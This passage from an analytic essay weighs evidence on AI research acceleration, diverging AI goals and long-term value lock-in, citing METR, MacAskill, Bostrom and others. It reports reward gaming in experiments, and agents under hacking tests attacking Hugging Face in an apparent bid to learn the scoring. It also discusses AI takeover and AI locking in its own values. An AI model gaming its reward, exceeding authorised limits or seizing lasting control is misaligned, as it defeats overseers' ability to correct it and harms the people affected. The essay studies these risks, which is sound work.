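If the first doubling takes 12 months and *d* is 3, the next two take 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down. If *d* is 1.5, they take 9 and 6.75 months, and infinitely many doublings happen within 48 months in the model. In Thorstad's own example, chips doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014 while research increased eighteenfold. That is about 15% more research for each doubling, or a *d* of 1.15, which is well within the range that leads to an explosion in the model.

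This reply's weak point is its assumption that doubling the systems' ability doubles the research. Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks applies here. If one-tenth of a process can't be sped up, the whole process can never go more than ten times as fast. However capable their software is, researchers must still wait for experiments to run and for factories to make chips.

The best evidence so far comes from METR, which examined internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the main findings. Anthropic was improving its systems' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR thought it could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain this, and guessed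 that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

Anthropic's own estimates had been somewhat lower. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that six weeks earlier the company had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. A later estimate was 1.7, and METR's figure on Anthropic's index, which included unreleased systems, was 1.9.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways. According to Infobae, METR also warned that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, and that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check. Bostrom had only a model, and there are now data, but readers have to rely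 largely on METR's judgement of them.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest system let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave these answers little weight, partly because individuals can speed up without the company doing so. That reason supports Thorstad's point about bottlenecks. If AI made half of the work 12 times faster and left the other half unchanged, the work as a whole would go only about 1.8 times faster.

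We would expect a twofold speed-up early on whether the process later exploded or stalled. If it were 90% likely before an explosion and 45% likely before a stall, seeing it would favour an explosion by only 2 to 1. METR found no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months but wasn't confident about that.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) draw bolder conclusions in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculate that AI is multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. (If 80% of a doubling is due to AI, its share is 2^0.8, or 1.74.) This puts AI research five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario by the same group. They now expect that in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development, a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human researchers without AI. Before this update, even the boldest of them had given this only a 50% chance before 2029. They wrote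 quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

Ord is more doubtful. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* contrasts Yudkowsky's older picture, in which one program keeps rewriting its own code until it is superintelligent, with today's process, in which thousands of researchers and AI systems improve AI together. Ord thinks this gradual process probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, because coding may not be what limits progress. Researchers also have to choose experiments and notice which problems matter. AI's help with this research is uneven. OpenAI reports that its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring the training of new systems, 35% in launching that training, and 25% in writing the code for running finished systems, so even coding is far from solved.

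In the older picture of lock-in, one system could pull ahead of everyone else within days and then impose its goals. The evidence supports slower progress, with several companies advancing at once and people still involved.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, try to make the argument without relying on self-improvement. They argue that once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers, we should expect about a century of technological progress in a decade, even if computing power stops growing and algorithms improve more slowly. This avoids the claim Thorstad mainly criticises, but it still assumes that AI can do the researchers' work, including the parts that need judgement.

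### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, who objected to using probabilities of extinction in policy, set out their own view of the future in the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world as electricity did, over decades. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and working methods, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI will spread only as fast as people and institutions can adapt to it, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also distinguish intelligence from power, and expect people to remain in control because even a very clever system can do only what people give it the means to do.

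This is a strong reply to anyone who infers a transformed economy directly from test scores. It is less effective against the claim that AI will speed up AI research, because only a few companies need to adopt the technology for that to happen, and they are adopting it quickly. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October, 62% more than in September.

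MacAskill accepts that institutions are slow, but this alarms him, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor find it reassuring. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that AI might soon run private companies while governments lagged far behind. To illustrate the danger, he imagined the technological progress of the last century happening in a decade, with people still thinking at their usual speed, so that the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted little more than a day.

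They would disagree less if they knew whether an AI company, or a government that controlled one, could use rapid research to gain power over everyone else before others responded. Current measurements have almost nothing to do with that question. Kapoor was not surprised by METR's finding that AI still struggles with open-ended tasks, and he welcomed the attempt to measure how well it does on them.

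### Whether AI's goals will diverge

Bostrom's argument that AI could end up with dangerous goals relied on two general theses. One was instrumental convergence, the idea behind Omohundro's argument about drives. The other, which Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. In defending it, he defined intelligence as skill at finding means to ends, and a system can be highly skilled at that whatever its ends are.

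In 2021 Müller, who had run the survey with Bostrom, and Michael Cannon argued that the standard argument for AI risk isn't valid because it uses "intelligence" in two senses. The premise that AI will outdo people at everything seems to require general intelligence, which includes the ability to think about one's own goals and change them. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only if intelligence means skill at finding means to ends. They argue that a system with general intelligence might well notice that a goal such as making paperclips was stupid or wrong.

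Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini reply in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without any such change of heart. If general intelligence and terrible goals often go together in humans, they could in machines too.

A defender can also avoid the ambiguity by using "intelligence" to mean instrumental skill throughout, and adding the premise that such skill is enough to make a system dangerous. Bales and colleagues point out that the argument needs only systems that are very good at tasks useful for gaining power, such as hacking or persuasion, and not a single quantity called intelligence. These changes make the argument valid, but it is still uncertain whether a system could be that capable without ever questioning its goals.

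Even if both of Bostrom's theses are true, we may not learn much from them. As the AI researcher Ben Goertzel has pointed out, the important question is which goals future systems will actually have, and their makers don't choose goals at random from all possible goals. Eric Drexler argues that people could build very capable systems with no goals of their own in the relevant sense.

Experiments have since shown how unwanted behaviour can arise. Bales and colleagues describe a system that researchers wanted to win a boat-racing game, but rewarded for points. It steered in circles to collect points and never finished the race. In another experiment, a system learned to gather shields in a world with monsters, and kept gathering them in worlds without monsters. Here the researchers had rewarded the right thing, but the system learned a habit that was useful only in training.

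More serious cases followed in 2026, when AI agents working on real computers did things their developers had not authorised. In July, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI systems and data. METR, which investigated, thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would be scored.

These events are good evidence against the view that developers can already make capable agents respect limits, but weaker evidence about lasting goals. Bostrom's argument concerns a system that pursues the same goal in every situation and protects that goal from change. The agents in July seem to have been pursuing success at their immediate task. Incidents like this would be about equally likely whether AI systems were acquiring lasting goals of their own or merely pursuing each task too single-mindedly, so they do little to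 distinguish the two. A system that kept pursuing the same end across many unrelated tasks, even when doing so made it worse at them, would be better evidence of lasting goals.

Developers have responded too. OpenAI says that its researchers' effort on safety grew by 77% between January and September, and that this growth sped up significantly after it responded to the attack. This slightly strengthens the view that people will have several chances to correct mistakes before a disaster.

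However, AI could lock in values without developing goals of its own. People could give a system a lasting goal, for example by ordering it to keep their government in power.

### Whether anyone could keep values in force

*Superintelligence* suggested that the first superintelligent system might become powerful enough to form what Bostrom called a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. *What is lock-in* credits the physicist Jess Riedel with using this idea to define lock-in. If the decision-maker's values don't change, they are locked in. For years, few people examined this step closely. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, published on Cold Takes, Karnofsky calls lock-in a weak point of his own "most important century" argument. He describes his main treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy", with no in-depth technical report behind it.

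*AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) was the first thorough attempt to fill the gap. It assumes that AI can do everything a person can, at least as well and as cheaply, and argues that an institution run by such systems could pursue almost any set of values for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

First, the institution has to preserve its values exactly. It could store them as an AI system that gives clear answers about new situations, keep copies in many places, and correct any errors. The mechanism is well understood, since computers already correct errors this way. Suppose there are ten copies, each with a 1% chance of being lost in any year, and the institution replaces lost copies every year. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is 1 in 10^20, or about 1 in 100 billion over a billion years. A cause that could destroy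 every copy at once would matter far more than ordinary accidents.

The systems that carry out the work must also keep those values as they learn. Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting the original system to decide hard cases, resetting other systems often, and having many slightly different copies vote. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. But nobody yet knows how to give an AI system exactly the intended values. Finnveden and colleagues expect this to be possible with enough time and effort, and note that people could permanently lose control to AI if they fail.

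Finally, the institution has to survive outside threats. If it already dominates the world militarily and economically, it could watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building weapons or rival institutions. It could also rebuild after natural disasters and leave the Earth before the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable. The main exceptions they give are alien civilisations, the eventual end of usable resources, and physical events that disrupt the whole universe.

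"AGI and Lock-in" claims only that lock-in is feasible, and says little about whether anyone would want to bring it about. Showing that lock-in is feasible doesn't by itself show that it is likely. The paper has also had fairly little outside criticism, and it was written by people close to the community that first made the argument. Riedel, for example, wrote his early notes while working at Open Philanthropy.

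In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias), the economist Robin Hanson criticises the idea of permanent lock-in. He argues that even a power that dominated the Earth for a very long time would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. He is right that this isn't forever, but a billion years is long enough for almost everything the hinge of history hypothesis requires.

The lack of relevant experience is a bigger problem. For an institution to have an even chance of lasting a million years, its average risk of failing each year must be below about 1 in 1.4 million. A religion that has lasted 2,000 years suggests a risk of very roughly 1 in 2,000, which is about 700 times too high. The argument is that AI would make institutions last much longer, but historical institutions didn't have AI, so we can't extrapolate from them.

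In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but always settles somewhere. In the past, rulers died, their successors had different values, and inventions upset the balance of power. Advanced AI could remove these causes of change if it let rulers live indefinitely or choose their successors' values, and if society eventually ran out of important things to invent. He also thinks whoever first settled other star systems might be able to defend them indefinitely.

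MacAskill suggests that lock-in could begin modestly. A government that was very likely to stay in power for 10 years could use them to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. Seventeen such steps would cover more than a million years. If each step had a 90% chance of success, the government would have about a 17% chance of completing them all; at 99% per step, it would have about an 84% chance. So the government would need to face very little risk at each step, even as the steps got longer. The mechanisms he describes might make that possible, but no one has measured how reliable any of them would be.

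### Whether MacAskill changed his mind

MacAskill is now much more willing to believe that we live at a crucial time. He thinks it reasonably likely that events within our lifetimes will have extremely persistent effects. He also expects this century to reduce the variance in the value of the future by about a third, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. If the variance instead fell by equal amounts over 100,000 centuries, ours would account for 0.001% of the reduction, so his figure is over 30,000 times higher. Ours might still not be the most influential century, because a later one might reduce the variance more, or people now might not be able to steer what happens. But his estimate is hard to reconcile with the credence of 0.1% to 1% he gave in 2019 to ours being the most influential. He doesn't derive the figure of a third, so it too is an informal judgement.

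He explained the change in his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, which describes him as "wrong(ish)" on the hinge of history. In the earlier essay (which he misdated to 2017), he had reasoned mostly from a low prior and a century of steady progress. Since then he had informally compared that approach with reasoning from the details of how things work, and he thought the detailed reasoning had done better on the spread of the coronavirus, the arrival of a vaccine, the growth of solar power and the progress of AI. He acknowledged that superforecasters don't share many of his current views.

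He said that he wished he had tested this more formally. Without a list of predictions made in advance, it is easy to remember mainly the successes of people one has come to agree with. His four examples also concern events that people could check within a few years, and most involve measured trends. They support trusting detailed reasoning about next year's AI systems much more strongly than they support trusting it about an institution that is supposed to last a million years.

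His other reason was that the evidence about AI had improved. Researchers had measured the growth of computing power and the efficiency of algorithms, and AI systems were doing well on tests of their ability to do machine learning research. He also argued that the next five or ten years are special because investment in AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. This kind of evidence distinguishes our time from the centuries just after it, which his earlier argument from economic growth couldn't do.

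So MacAskill has mostly changed his mind for a reason that fits his original standard. Some of the data and trends he found missing in 2019 now exist, although they concern AI's abilities, not the permanence of its effects. He hasn't said what, if anything, was wrong with his low prior.

MacAskill's later work treats a possible intelligence explosion as a practical problem. Forethought's *William MacAskill* lists articles from January to April 2026 that propose an international project to develop AGI and a global convention to govern the intelligence explosion. In January he and Mia Taylor also published "Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage", whose title suggests that how soon AI arrives and how much anyone can do about it are separate questions.

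### How far the evidence carries

Evidence that AI will match people makes lock-in more likely, because lock-in of this kind needs very capable AI. The size of the increase depends on how likely the other claims are. Suppose, to keep things simple, that a lasting lock-in requires AI to match people and then to speed up its own development a great deal. Its values could then come from AI systems whose goals have diverged or from the people who control them, so

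P(lock-in) = P(AI matches people) × P(it speeds up, if so) × [P(goals diverge) × P(AI locks in its values) + P(goals don't diverge) × P(people lock in theirs)]

Suppose you begin with 50% for AI matching people, 30% for it then speeding up its own development, and 30% for its goals diverging. You also think AI systems with such goals would have a 10% chance of locking them in, and that people in control of AI would have a 3% chance of locking in theirs. The table shows what happens as you raise these invented figures one after another, keeping the earlier changes:

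| Change | Probability of lasting lock-in |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8% |
| AI matches people: from 50% to 95% | 1.5% |
| It speeds up its own development: from 30% to 70% | 3.4% |
| Its goals diverge: from 30% to 60% | 4.8% |
| AI or people lock in their values: from 10% and 3% to 50% and 15% | 24% |

If the other figures stay the same, raising the probability that AI will match people from 50% to 95% multiplies the probability of lock-in by only 1.9, though it requires evidence with a Bayes factor of 19. Even certainty that AI will match people would only double the probability of lock-in.

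Tom Davidson, a colleague of MacAskill's at Forethought, argues that the recent evidence for faster progress also makes an intelligence explosion more likely. But even if we were certain that AI would match people and then rapidly improve itself, the original estimate would rise only from 0.8% to 5.1%. Raising it further requires evidence about goals and, above all, about whether anyone could keep values in force.

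The people who first made the argument correctly expected rapid progress when many others didn't, which is some reason to give their views more weight. But in the persuasion tournament, forecasters who did better on short-range questions didn't hold noticeably different views about 2100.

More direct evidence about lock-in will be hard to get. Researchers could set up 1,000 small AI-run institutions, give each a fixed set of rules, and see whether any drifted from them over ten years. If none did, that would be a combined 10,000 years without a failure. That result would still be compatible with a risk of drift of about 1 in 3,300 a year for each institution, which is more than 400 times too high for an even chance of keeping its rules for a million years.
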